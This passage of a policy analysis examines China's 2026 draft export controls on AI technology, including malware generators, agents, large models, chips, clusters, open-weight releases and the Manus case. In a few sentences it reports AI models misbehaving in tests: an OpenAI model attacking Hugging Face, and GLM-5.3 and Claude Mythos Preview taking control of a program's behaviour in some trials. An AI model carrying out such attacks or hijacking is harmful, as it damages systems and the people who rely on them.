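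These skills would help an attacker, because a real intrusion takes many steps and many tools. The simulated attack on a company that Claude Mythos Preview completed in April had 32 steps. But the same skills would help an accounts department just as much, and none of the tests measures hacking. 荣 expects them to affect the office and productivity agents of companies such as Tencent, Alibaba and Zhipu.

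The draft also has a separate set of conditions, and an agent must meet all of them. It must plan 20 steps deep or run ten agents at once, control at least ten units while making complex decisions within 200 milliseconds, and beat more than 90% of humans on standard game benchmarks. Rong places this technology in the field of advanced defence, though game-playing systems from NetEase and Tencent may also qualify. A system that can direct ten units this quickly in a strategy game might be adapted to direct ten drones. This is a real security reason, but it is closer to what MOFCOM said about solar cells, which have military customers, than to what it said about AI.

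A business deal probably did more than hacking to put agents on the list. Manus, a general-purpose AI agent developed in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in the summer of 2025. In December the American company Meta announced it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the deal in April 2026, and in August Manus said it was independent again. 荣 thinks the affair gave the new controls an important push. The registration duty also seems designed for such cases, since it applies when a technology's owner or controller becomes foreign.

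### Large models, chips and clusters

The entry for large models is the most important commercially. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 easily passes the size test, with 2.8 trillion parameters according to *China* (2026), a note from the risk consultancy AKE Group. 荣 also puts Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 above 2 trillion. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion, but 荣 counts it among the world's top ten. These classifications are 荣's own. MOFCOM has named no models, and Token Runner could not confirm which ones the list would cover.

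A model's size is a poor guide to its danger, and even to the amount of computing used to train it. Many large models use only a small share of their parameters for each token (a fragment of text). A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as six times the number of these active parameters times the number of tokens in the training data. Suppose a model has 2 trillion parameters, uses 50 billion for each token and is trained on 30 trillion tokens. Its training would take about 9 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth of the draft's computing threshold. The model would still need a licence because of its size, while a smaller model that is better at hacking might not.

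The chip entries have the weakest connection to attacks. They cover the design of AI processors, flash memory and working memory, and 荣 observes that the ministries set a fairly low technical threshold. Foreign companies have designed chips at 14 nanometres for more than ten years, so a hostile buyer could get the knowledge from many other sources. The controls also don't stop Chinese companies from selling finished chips, so an attacker who needs computing power could buy those without having the designs. 荣 says the main purpose is to stop foreign companies from obtaining China's chip and memory technology through joint ventures. That is a reasonable industrial policy, but "keeping a technical lead" doesn't describe it well, because China is behind in chip design and is trying to catch up.

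The security argument is stronger for clusters, because companies use them to train large models. The listed technologies include high-speed links between chips, ways to keep a long training run going when parts fail, and software for combining different kinds of chips. If each card in a 10,000-card cluster performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, the cluster needs about 290 days to reach 10^26 operations. So the cluster threshold is roughly the size a developer needs to train a model that meets the computing threshold within a year. If such models are dangerous, restricting the technology used to train them makes some sense.

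But the danger is remote by then, because a criminal group isn't going to build a 10,000-card cluster. The likely buyers are governments and large companies. 荣's example is a Chinese company exporting a complete computing centre to the Middle East or Southeast Asia. MOFCOM may have good reasons to review such a deal, but keeping malware away from criminals is hardly the main one.

### The top-ten test and the promise to delist

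According to Token Runner, officials would judge a model's rank at the time of export, using mainstream public evaluations. A model could therefore drop out of the top ten without changing. In July, independent evaluators placed Kimi K3 third among model families, behind Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. American companies released several new models in the autumn. Every model that overtakes Kimi K3 lowers its rank without making it any less capable.

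Kimi K3 would stay on the list because of its size. A closed model with 1.6 trillion parameters might not, and its developer could become free to export it because an American company had launched something better. The top-ten test could also cover harmless models, since there will always be ten models at the top. If officials count individual versions rather than model families, a few American developers could fill all ten places.

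The promise to delist technology has a similar problem. MOFCOM said it would promptly remove technology from the catalogue once it is "not advanced or outdated". That is a natural rule for protecting a technical lead, because old technology is worth little, but old technology can still be dangerous. Old malware still works against a hospital that hasn't updated its computers, and an old method of making a pathogen more infectious is as dangerous as when it was invented. MOFCOM made the promise about the catalogue as a whole, so on its face it applies to both prohibitions. A rule based on danger would remove an entry once there were adequate defences against it.

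The chip entries also make the promise hard to interpret. If "advanced" means close to the world's best, 14-nanometre chip design would already qualify for removal. The ministries must either mean advanced by Chinese standards or have another reason to keep the entry.

### Capability as a stand-in for danger

MOFCOM could give a decent answer to much of this, although it hasn't done so publicly. Officials can't list every dangerous skill in advance, because even developers don't know which skills a new model will have, as Z.ai found with GLM-5.3. More capable models tend to be better at most coding tasks, including hacking, so a general threshold at least catches models that deserve a closer look.

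Even the top-ten test partly fits the security reason. Defenders use the newest models to find and fix flaws, so the flaws a much weaker model finds will often have been fixed already. If ten better models are available, denying a buyer the eleventh also achieves little. The same reasons could justify removing outdated technology from the list.

This is a good argument for watching powerful models, but it supports a somewhat different test from the one in the draft. If the worry is hacking, officials could rank models by hacking ability, which government institutes in Britain and the United States already test. Officials could also compare closed models with models that anyone can download, as the 2025 American rule did. Under the draft, a closed Chinese model ranked eighth would need a licence even if the weights of the third-ranked model were free online.

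The answer also requires officials to be most careful with the most capable models when those models leave China permanently, but the draft does nearly the opposite.

### What the ministries would leave open

MOFCOM would treat the same technology differently depending on how it goes abroad.

| How the technology goes abroad | Proposed treatment | Does this reach malicious-code technology? |
|---|---|---|
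| It is already public through open source or papers | Not controlled | Apparently yes |
| The company publishes it as open source for the first time | Automatic licensing | Presumably not |
| The company installs a restricted model on its own overseas cloud | Automatic licensing may apply | No |
| Foreigners use a restricted model through an API, app, website or online software service, or in a lightweight version on a device | Not controlled as a large-model export | No |
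| The company installs a restricted model in other places abroad | Ordinary licence | No |

Automatic licensing would also cover a Chinese company's own computing centres abroad, having chips made abroad, joint research that uses overseas resources, and work on international standards.

Most of these exemptions do not affect the malicious-code ban. MOFCOM mentioned only restricted technology when it explained the rules for overseas clouds and online access. Its offer on open source covers "AI technology" in general, but banned technology cannot be exported even with a licence.

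The exception is technology that is already public. MOFCOM put this exclusion directly after its description of all 23 AI technologies and did not limit it to the restricted ones, so a malware generator that anyone can download would seem to be outside the ban. The exclusion is practical, because China can't use an export rule to recall software that is already on servers in other countries. Oddly, though, a Chinese programmer who published a new malware generator would break the rules, and any company in China could then apparently export it.

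An easy fix would be to deny the exclusion to prohibited technology that became public through an illegal export. That wouldn't retrieve the tool, but it would stop Chinese companies from selling it with support and training.

The treatment of restricted models is harder to defend. Kendra Schaefer, who leads technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, explained the basic problem on the Trivium China Podcast in July. A developer can withdraw a closed model the day it turns out to be dangerous, but nobody can get a model's weights back once they have been published.

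By that standard, MOFCOM is right to regulate online access lightly, because the provider keeps the weights, can watch what customers do and can cut them off. Automatic licensing for a company's own overseas cloud is also reasonable, and MOFCOM justified it by calling the risk "relatively controllable". But open-source releases would also get automatic licensing, even though they are the least controllable kind of export.

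Suppose a Chinese developer wants to install a restricted model on the servers of a bank in Frankfurt. The developer knows the customer and can forbid the bank by contract to pass the model on, but it would still need an ordinary licence, which can take 45 working days. If it instead published the weights for anyone to use, including criminals, it would get a licence almost immediately. Because the model would then be public, the developer could install it at the bank without another licence.

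MOFCOM said that automatic licensing would "basically" let companies export as soon as they report. That wording may let officials stop a release that alarms them, but the ministry didn't say when they would. Schaefer doubted that the ministry could judge the safety of models itself, and thought it would have to rely on another body's tests. She recalled that when China told regulators to approve only safe data exports, without defining "safe", they stopped approving anything. Automatic licensing avoids that problem, probably because officials would check very little.

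There is also a security argument for openness. Yuyuan Tantian points out that testing a model costs far less than training one, so published weights let many more researchers look for dangers and build protections. Schaefer gave an example from the summer, when an OpenAI model attacked the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test. The site tried to investigate with commercial American models, but their safeguards couldn't tell a defender from an attacker, so it used Zhipu's open GLM-5.2 instead.

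That benefit is real and may outweigh the harm, but it depends on researchers having time to act on what they find. A safety test before releasing the weights would keep most of the benefit and catch some dangers while the developer could still address them. In July Schaefer guessed that China might choose something like this, with immediate online access to a new model and a security review before anyone could download it. The draft keeps the online access but has no such review.

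### GLM-5.3 under the proposed rules

The release of GLM-5.3 is a useful test, because few models fit the ministry's general worry better. According to EconoTimes, Z.ai released the model on 14 August 2026 and published its weights two weeks later. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an American government body that tests models, found it the best at cyber tasks among the open-weight models it evaluated, and about four months behind the best American models. In an Anthropic test with 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 took full control of what a program did next in 4% of trials, compared with 6% for Claude Mythos Preview.

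If the new catalogue had been in force that August, Z.ai could have offered the model online to foreigners on the 14th without a model-export licence. Two weeks later, it would have needed a licence for the weights only if the model met one of the thresholds. Even that licence would have been automatic, judging by the summary in *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026), a report from the Chinese business news site Caixin (财新网).

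An attacker could therefore have downloaded GLM-5.3 at about the same time with or without the new rules. The malicious-code ban would change this only if it covered general models that can write malware, which is an unlikely reading.

The obvious objection to the draft is that attackers can already get what they need from open weights or online services. The recorded attacks support this objection, since most users of the ARTEX hacking tool seem to have relied on ordinary Chinese models, which MOFCOM would leave available.

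Supporters of the draft can reply that this objection misunderstands what the draft controls. 荣 says the real restrictions apply to selling technology abroad, licensing it for use there, putting its owner under foreign control, and installing unpublished restricted models overseas. Yuyuan Tantian likewise says officials are regulating the act of exporting rather than the technology itself. On this account, nobody should expect the rules to stop a criminal from downloading a public model.

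The reply that the controls target unpublished know-how makes the draft coherent, but it weakens the security reason for most of the AI entries. Such know-how includes training methods, source code and chip designs. A criminal who wants help with an attack needs a finished model and has little use for a better training method, but a rival company or foreign government could use the method to build its own models. Controls on know-how would therefore mainly stop competitors rather than attackers.

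Malicious-code technology is different because a private system that generates malware and tests it against current antivirus products is both unpublished know-how and something an attacker would want. Much the same is true of a new method for finding software flaws. The reply works well for the entries that concern attacks directly, but much less well for the models, chips and clusters.

### From the July talks to the October draft

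The talks with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu give some evidence of what the ministries were considering. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, which excerpts the *Financial Times* report of July, says officials discussed limits on sending key training data overseas and on letting foreign users download weights. Foreign customers would still have been able to use the models online. Andrew Polk, Trivium's co-founder, said on the podcast that officials had reportedly also discussed stopping manufacturers abroad from making chips designed by Huawei, Alibaba and ByteDance.

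Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls*, an AI newsletter article, said the options at that stage ranged from light registration to keeping the most capable future models in China. It added that the state planning agency was involved and that officials had not decided anything.

By October, the proposals on model weights and chip manufacturing had become much milder. The draft would let companies publish new models and have chips made abroad under automatic licences. Yet the evidence of danger had grown in the meantime. Attackers began using ARTEX in August, the month Z.ai released GLM-5.3. If fear of attacks had been the main influence on the draft, the rules for open weights should have become stricter.

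Companies seem to have had more influence. Liu Hongmei and Liu Jing, lawyers at the Dacheng firm who took part in discussions of the draft, told Yuyuan Tantian that the ministries kept adjusting the control points for some AI entries as the industry developed, and that the published draft reflected many of the companies' concerns. They didn't say which concerns. It is also possible that the July reports, which relied on unnamed people, described ideas the ministries never seriously intended to adopt.

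A government can care about security and still decide that a control would do too much harm. Schaefer argued in July that a permanent ban on exporting open models would give up the strongest position Chinese technology had ever held abroad, because customers everywhere wanted cheap models they could run themselves. President Xi Jinping had just told the World AI Conference that China would encourage open-source development, before discussing the need to keep AI safe. The ministries had little room to restrict open weights after that. MOFCOM could have explained the trade-off, but it presented security and openness as compatible aims and did not mention that they conflict over published weights.

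### The first registrations

MiniMax gave notice on 23 October, a week after the registration duty began, that it had registered some of its models. This is an early example of how the interim rules work. Yuyuan Tantian reported the same day that DeepSeek had also registered, and that both companies had then published models and licensed them abroad.

So registration is quick, at least for leading companies, and it didn't stop either of them. This supports MOFCOM's assurance that it isn't closing the door on Chinese AI. The speed also left officials very little time to test the models for dangerous abilities. They may have tested them earlier or relied on the companies' own tests, but the registration form has no question about what a model can do if misused.

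The registrations still have some security value. If someone later used a licensed model in an attack, MOFCOM would know which foreign company had received it. It wouldn't know who had received an open-source model, because the form can't list everyone who will download the weights.

Neither case shows which models are on the list, since a cautious company might register a model that falls below every threshold. In October, MiniMax could register publication and foreign licensing together, but the final catalogue would separate them. Publishing a restricted model would still be nearly automatic, but licensing an unpublished one to a foreign company for use on that company's own servers would normally require officials to review the deal.

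## How observers received the reasoning

Most commentary on the October draft was about models, chips and the rivalry with Washington, with little about malicious code. A few commentators accepted the draft as a safety measure, but more thought China was keeping valuable technology at home or strengthening its position against the United States. Several held more than one of these views. Lawyers and consultants mostly explained what exporters had to do rather than discussing China's motives.

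### Attention to the malicious-code ban

| Account | Main emphasis | Malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| AsiaOne (Reuters) | Rivalry with the United States, overseas use of models | One sentence, in the ninth paragraph |
| Global Times | Outflow of core technology | Not mentioned |
| China Daily | Core technology, orderly expansion abroad | Not mentioned |
| Yuyuan Tantian | State data, sensitive uses, computing hardware | Not mentioned |
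| 荣 | Technological sovereignty, a blocked takeover | Named once as an example |
| Yicai Global | Neutral summary of the draft | First in a list of AI examples |

The three accounts that left out malicious code all come from state media. This is a little surprising, because the malware example was the ministry's most concrete argument. Editors may have thought readers cared more about models and chips, which affect far more companies. They may also have been reluctant to associate Chinese AI with malware, though this is a guess.

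荣's article in Nanfengchuang suggests another explanation. Near the beginning, 荣 gives malicious-code technology as an example of what the ministries would prohibit. But in 荣's later list of AI technologies that count as "national core assets", the only prohibited ones are models trained on core data and agents for sensitive settings. Malware generators seem out of place on such a list, because a government keeps its best chip designs at home for their value but might ban exports of malware generators even if they were worthless to its own industry. The ministry's main example is therefore hard to explain if the whole draft is meant to protect assets.

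MOFCOM's spokesperson gave journalists only a few sentences of security reasoning to report. Yuyuan Tantian noticed that the spokesperson had explained what the ministries would leave uncontrolled in more detail than what they would control. The account took this as a sign that the ministries mainly wanted to draw a boundary.

Headlines often made the draft sound harsher than it was. The Brussels Times' *China to heavily restrict AI export* (2026) is one example, and 荣's headline called the draft China's "AI ban". Yuyuan Tantian wrote its commentary partly to address whether China was about to end AI exports, a question circulating in the markets and foreign policy circles. MOFCOM had already said that companies could still export most AI technology freely. EconoTimes was unusual in mentioning cyber controls in its headline.

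Cybersecurity specialists seem to have said very little in public about the malicious-code ban. Antipov's article for the Russian site SecurityLab is a partial exception, but its point about tools that help both sides concerned vulnerability discovery. In 2015, by contrast, security companies attacked the American draft on intrusion software within weeks and eventually got it withdrawn. Chinese security companies may have raised similar objections privately, but there was hardly any public discussion of whether the ban would cover exploits, hosted tools or software for testing defences.

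### The draft as a safety measure

Zhao Qiuyan came closest to repeating the ministry's argument. Zhao told Global Times that listing some of the AI technologies was a new way "to prevent technology proliferation" and would help ensure that nobody used high-tech products to harm national security and international peace. In China Daily, Zhao called the draft a step forward in AI governance that would help balance innovation and security.

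This is fairly thin support, because Zhao is a senior engineer at the China Machinery Industry Information Institute, not a specialist in AI safety or hacking, and offered no evidence about either. Zhao's example has nothing to do with weapons or attacks, and either Zhao or Global Times got it wrong. The newspaper reported Zhao as saying that the ministries would prohibit "core" large models and restrict "important" ones, but in the draft those terms describe the data used to train a model. The ministries would restrict rather than prohibit the most capable models, and they would prohibit even a small model if its developer had trained it on core data.

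The word "proliferation" also caused some confusion. In arms control it means the spread of dangerous technology, and Zhao used it in a Global Times article when talking about peace. In the same article, an unnamed solar executive said the controls would keep new technologies from "losing their iterative momentum through disorderly proliferation". The executive was apparently worried that rivals would copy a technology before its inventors had finished improving it.

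Stronger evidence exists for the safety reading than Zhao offered. Beijing was already worried about AI-enabled cyberattacks, as AsiaOne reported, and attackers had been using ARTEX for about two months when the ministries published the draft. A ban on exporting techniques for enhancing pathogens is hard to explain as protection for a promising industry. This evidence supports the safety reading quite well for the entries on malware and pathogens, but much less for those on chip design, and Zhao's general remarks about proliferation don't add the missing support.

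Most of the commentary came from trade experts rather than specialists in AI safety, who could have tested the ministry's claim about human control, the weakest part of its argument.

### Keeping core technology in China

Cui Fan, a professor of international trade in Beijing, gave a different account of the danger. Cui told Global Times that the catalogue is meant to regulate the market in technology exports and safeguard China's "economic and technological rights and interests". Cui said some countries hold back Chinese research while forcing Chinese companies, directly or indirectly, to hand over technology, and that regular updates to the catalogue could prevent those companies from having cutting-edge technologies "cherry-picked".

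MOFCOM described criminals getting hold of a weapon and attacking a network, while Cui described foreign countries and companies getting hold of a good technology and China losing its advantage. Cui's argument centred on "interests", a word MOFCOM left out of its answer on AI. Ren Qing, a partner at Global Law Office in Beijing, combined the two aims, telling China Daily that the controls would protect "national security and development interests".

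The best evidence for Cui's reading comes from the July consultations. Regulators asked AI and chip companies how to keep Western buyers from acquiring China's best technology and most promising young firms, according to the *Financial Times* report that OODA Loop excerpted. The newspaper didn't name its sources, but the goal it attributes to officials isn't about malware.

荣 similarly concluded that the draft had brought Chinese AI governance into a new stage of "technological sovereignty first". On this view, the state must mark off its core assets before Chinese companies expand abroad on a large scale, so that those companies can compete freely within known limits.

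Chinese analysts summarized the approach of the biomedical entries as "control the roots, not the fruit". 虎嗅网's *“Manus效应”的辐射* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, explains that a drug company may freely sell the rights to its drugs abroad but may not transfer the platform used to develop them. The article counted 121 deals between January and June 2026 in which companies in mainland China transferred drug rights abroad, and only about five of these, or roughly 4%, transferred ownership of the technology. The ministries would therefore leave nearly all of the trade alone while keeping the underlying platforms in China.

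The phrase also describes much of the AI part of the draft, which would let companies sell finished products and online access but require a licence to export the technology behind them. It fits malicious code badly, because the finished product is what does the damage.

Open-source AI is the main problem for Cui's reading. If the ministries wanted above all to keep core technology in China, it is odd that they would let companies publish the weights of their best models under automatic licences. A partial answer is that a model's weights don't reveal how its developer trained it, so a company can publish a model and still keep its methods secret. But foreign developers can study the weights and build on them for free. The ministries seem to have judged that winning foreign users was worth allowing this.

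### The Manus case

Chinese commentators often explained the AI controls by pointing to Manus, the Chinese-built AI agent that Meta agreed to buy in December 2025. The agent had attracted great interest that spring, and the company moved to Singapore in the summer. According to 荣, Meta planned to build the agent into its products, including its Meta AI assistant.

Several Chinese ministries intervened less than two weeks after Meta's deal with Manus became public. In January 2026, MOFCOM spokesperson He Yadong announced an investigation into whether it complied with Chinese laws on export control, technology trade and foreign investment, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Manus Line*. But the companies had already completed the deal, and Manus engineers had joined Meta's team, according to the same newsletter's *The Exit*.

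In April, the office that reviews foreign investments for security risks prohibited Meta's purchase of Manus and ordered the parties to undo it. The office belongs to the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency. In July, a group of Chinese investors led by Tencent was in talks to buy Manus back at the price Meta had paid, according to China AI Dispatch's *The Silicon Curtain*. Manus announced in August that it had ended the arrangement with Meta and was independent again.

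荣 described the scheme as developing technology in China, setting up a shell company in Singapore and selling the package to a large American company. The Fudan Development Institute, a think tank in Shanghai, called this "going abroad by taking a bath", meaning the company had tried to wash off its Chinese origin. 虎嗅网's article concluded that regulators will look at substance rather than form. If the technology, team and data originated in China, the company has Chinese roots wherever it is registered. The USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, saw the case in much the same way. In May, its *China Bulletin* (2026) reported the case under a heading about China flexing its muscles "to Keep AI Innovations at Home".

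New State Council regulations on outbound investment then took effect on 1 July. *China's New Outbound Investment Rules Signal a Harder Line on AI*, from GMT8 Press, explains that investors need authorisation before they export restricted technologies or related data. The regulations also cover indirect transfers, such as sending staff abroad, giving technical guidance or running training programmes. 荣 says that the regulations govern companies' conduct, while the catalogue defines which technologies are core assets. The regulations therefore do little to control transfers of AI agents until a list of restricted technologies includes them.

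The timing supports the idea that Manus influenced the draft. According to Yuyuan Tantian, the ministries began preparing it in the first half of 2026, when the Manus investigation was under way or had just ended. The case also shows why officials might want an export rule in addition to investment reviews. By the time they blocked the purchase, the engineers were already working for Meta, and blocking it could not remove the knowledge they had brought with them. If the proposed entry on advanced agents had been in force in 2025, and Manus had met its thresholds, the company would probably have needed a licence to move its technology to Singapore, months before Meta announced the purchase.

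Officials blocked the Manus deal through a security review, although nobody accused Manus of generating malware and its agent was a general assistant for office work and research. Chinese regulators evidently use "security" broadly enough to cover the loss of a promising start-up, so the October draft's appeal to national security is compatible with both Cui's reading and Zhao's. The Manus case explains the entry on agents and the registration duty for takeovers fairly well, but it doesn't explain the malicious-code entry.

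### A move in the rivalry with Washington

Foreign coverage mostly presented the draft as part of the competition between China and the United States. AsiaOne's Reuters report opened by describing AI technologies as tools Beijing considers vital to national security and competition with Washington. Token Runner called the draft China's "answer" to American controls on AI chips that began in 2022. In July, when the controls were still a rumour, Hsiao (2026) wrote in *Beijing's rumored AI model debate signals new era of technology controls* that limits on access to Chinese models would mirror recent moves in Washington.

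Some Chinese writers agreed but didn't consider it a criticism. 荣 wrote that a control list gives China bargaining chips and a bottom line in international talks on AI governance. 虎嗅网's article described the draft as a set of tools to match those of Washington, which has put pressure on Chinese biotechnology through legislation and trade investigations. MOFCOM said the revision doesn't target any country, but these writers evidently weren't convinced.

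Yuyuan Tantian made a more careful case, contrasting the American approach, which sorts countries by how far Washington trusts them, with China's use of measurable technical thresholds that apply to every destination. It hoped that other countries would accept such standards, which would give China more say in setting international rules. But it also said the system would allow "targeted interception" of particular transfers. The two aims are in tension because, although the thresholds are neutral, officials decide each licence application separately, and trade policy is one of their criteria. They could refuse an American buyer and approve a Malaysian one for the same technology.

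The draft appeared during an uneasy truce. In September, before President Xi Jinping visited Washington, Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety*, predicted little agreement on AI. The two governments did agree to hold talks on it, and they set up a channel for reporting incidents involving advanced AI. They also agreed to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, according to China Money Network (2026), which summarises a report in the Emirati newspaper The National. These agreements set no limits on what either side could build or export. Li (2026), in *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, had argued in July that the coming dialogue showed the rivalry was changing rather than easing, since both governments were tightening their control over advanced AI.

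Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, saw the draft as further evidence that the truce was fragile. According to China Money Network, she warned that the United States might soon retaliate with restrictions of its own.

More American measures did follow:

- By 21 October, the US government had told its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products.
- On 16 November, the Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to data centres abroad that serve Chinese companies. It did so days before a scheduled meeting between Trump and Xi, according to *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026).
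- In late November, US trade officials proposed extra tariffs on China and 13 other economies, as reported in Xinhua's *Chinese business community urges U.S. to withdraw proposed tariffs* (2026).
- On 29 November, a White House adviser said that chip controls would become tighter still if the most advanced chips turned out to have reached China, according to Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*.

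Cutler's warning seems right in hindsight, but none of these measures was clearly a response to the draft, and Washington had plenty of other reasons to act. The tariffs came out of an investigation into excess manufacturing capacity and would also hit 13 other economies. The chip rule closed a gap that had long worried American officials. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Rhodium Group described an American government torn between making deals with China and enforcing its chip controls, and expected it to end up somewhere between the two.

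The US government doesn't appear to have responded publicly to the draft. That may be because the draft does little immediate harm to American interests, or because American officials were occupied with their own disagreements about chips.

Retaliation is also a weak explanation for the draft. China can retaliate quickly. Cui recounts in *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* that in 2025 the Commerce Department extended its blacklists to companies half owned by firms already on them, and MOFCOM issued several announcements of its own ten days later. The 2026 draft took months to prepare and came out about three weeks after a fairly friendly summit.

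The idea that China wanted leverage is more plausible, because a government can offer to soften or delay a draft. But the AI entries don't give it much. American companies have the best models, and a government that has just told its agencies to stop using Chinese AI will not worry much about losing access to it. Medicine gives China more leverage. According to Global Times, overseas licensing deals for new Chinese drugs passed $130 billion in 2025, but the ministries exempted most of that trade. Solar manufacturing, where China leads the world, probably offers more leverage than either.

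On 21 October, five days after publishing its security case, MOFCOM responded to the American ban on Chinese AI by accusing Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security", according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). It also urged the United States to make good use of the new AI dialogue. The ministry could point out that the American order singles out Chinese companies, while the Chinese draft names no country. But its complaint that the United States had used security as a pretext for holding back competitors could also be made about the October draft, which several Chinese commentators had just praised for protecting China's lead.

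### What exporters made of it

Lawyers and consultants had less to say about the ministry's reasons. Leonhard Xu of Sinolytics, a consultancy in Berlin, said the announcement was so broad that it would take time to assess. Xu stressed that the registration duty applied at once, even to exports already under way, and that in most cases a control isn't a ban. Ting Peng, a trade-compliance partner at BZW Law Firm, pointed out that registration reaches well beyond ordinary technology contracts and could affect cross-border investments, sales of intellectual property and corporate deals, especially in biopharmaceuticals. China Money Network summarises both views.

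Neither of them needed to decide whether MOFCOM's argument was sound, because an exporter has to register either way. The reasons will matter more once officials start deciding licence applications. A company that wants to sell vulnerability-discovery technology to a foreign bank would want to know what risk officials see in the sale, but MOFCOM gave no reason for listing that technology. Liu Jing and Liu Hongmei, the Dacheng lawyers who took part in the consultations, told Yuyuan Tantian that companies were now mainly waiting for clearer operating guidance.

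The first registrations caused some confusion abroad. In Chinese, Yuyuan Tantian wrote only that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and then proceeded with their releases and overseas licensing. Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, quoted an English version in which the companies had "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". That sounds like permission, and *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) called it an "approval". But nothing in MOFCOM's notice lets officials refuse a registration. Readers of the English reports could easily conclude that the government had examined both companies' models and found them safe to export, but there is no public evidence that it did.

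Chinese AI companies seem fairly relaxed. At the World AI Conference in the summer, their leaders said the government had not pressed them to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. The ministries had also consulted the main companies before publishing the draft, which would give those companies less reason to complain.

No company or trade association appears to have published any comment it filed by the 15 November deadline, so it is unclear whether anyone asked the ministries to define "malicious code" or to exempt people who write it to test defences.
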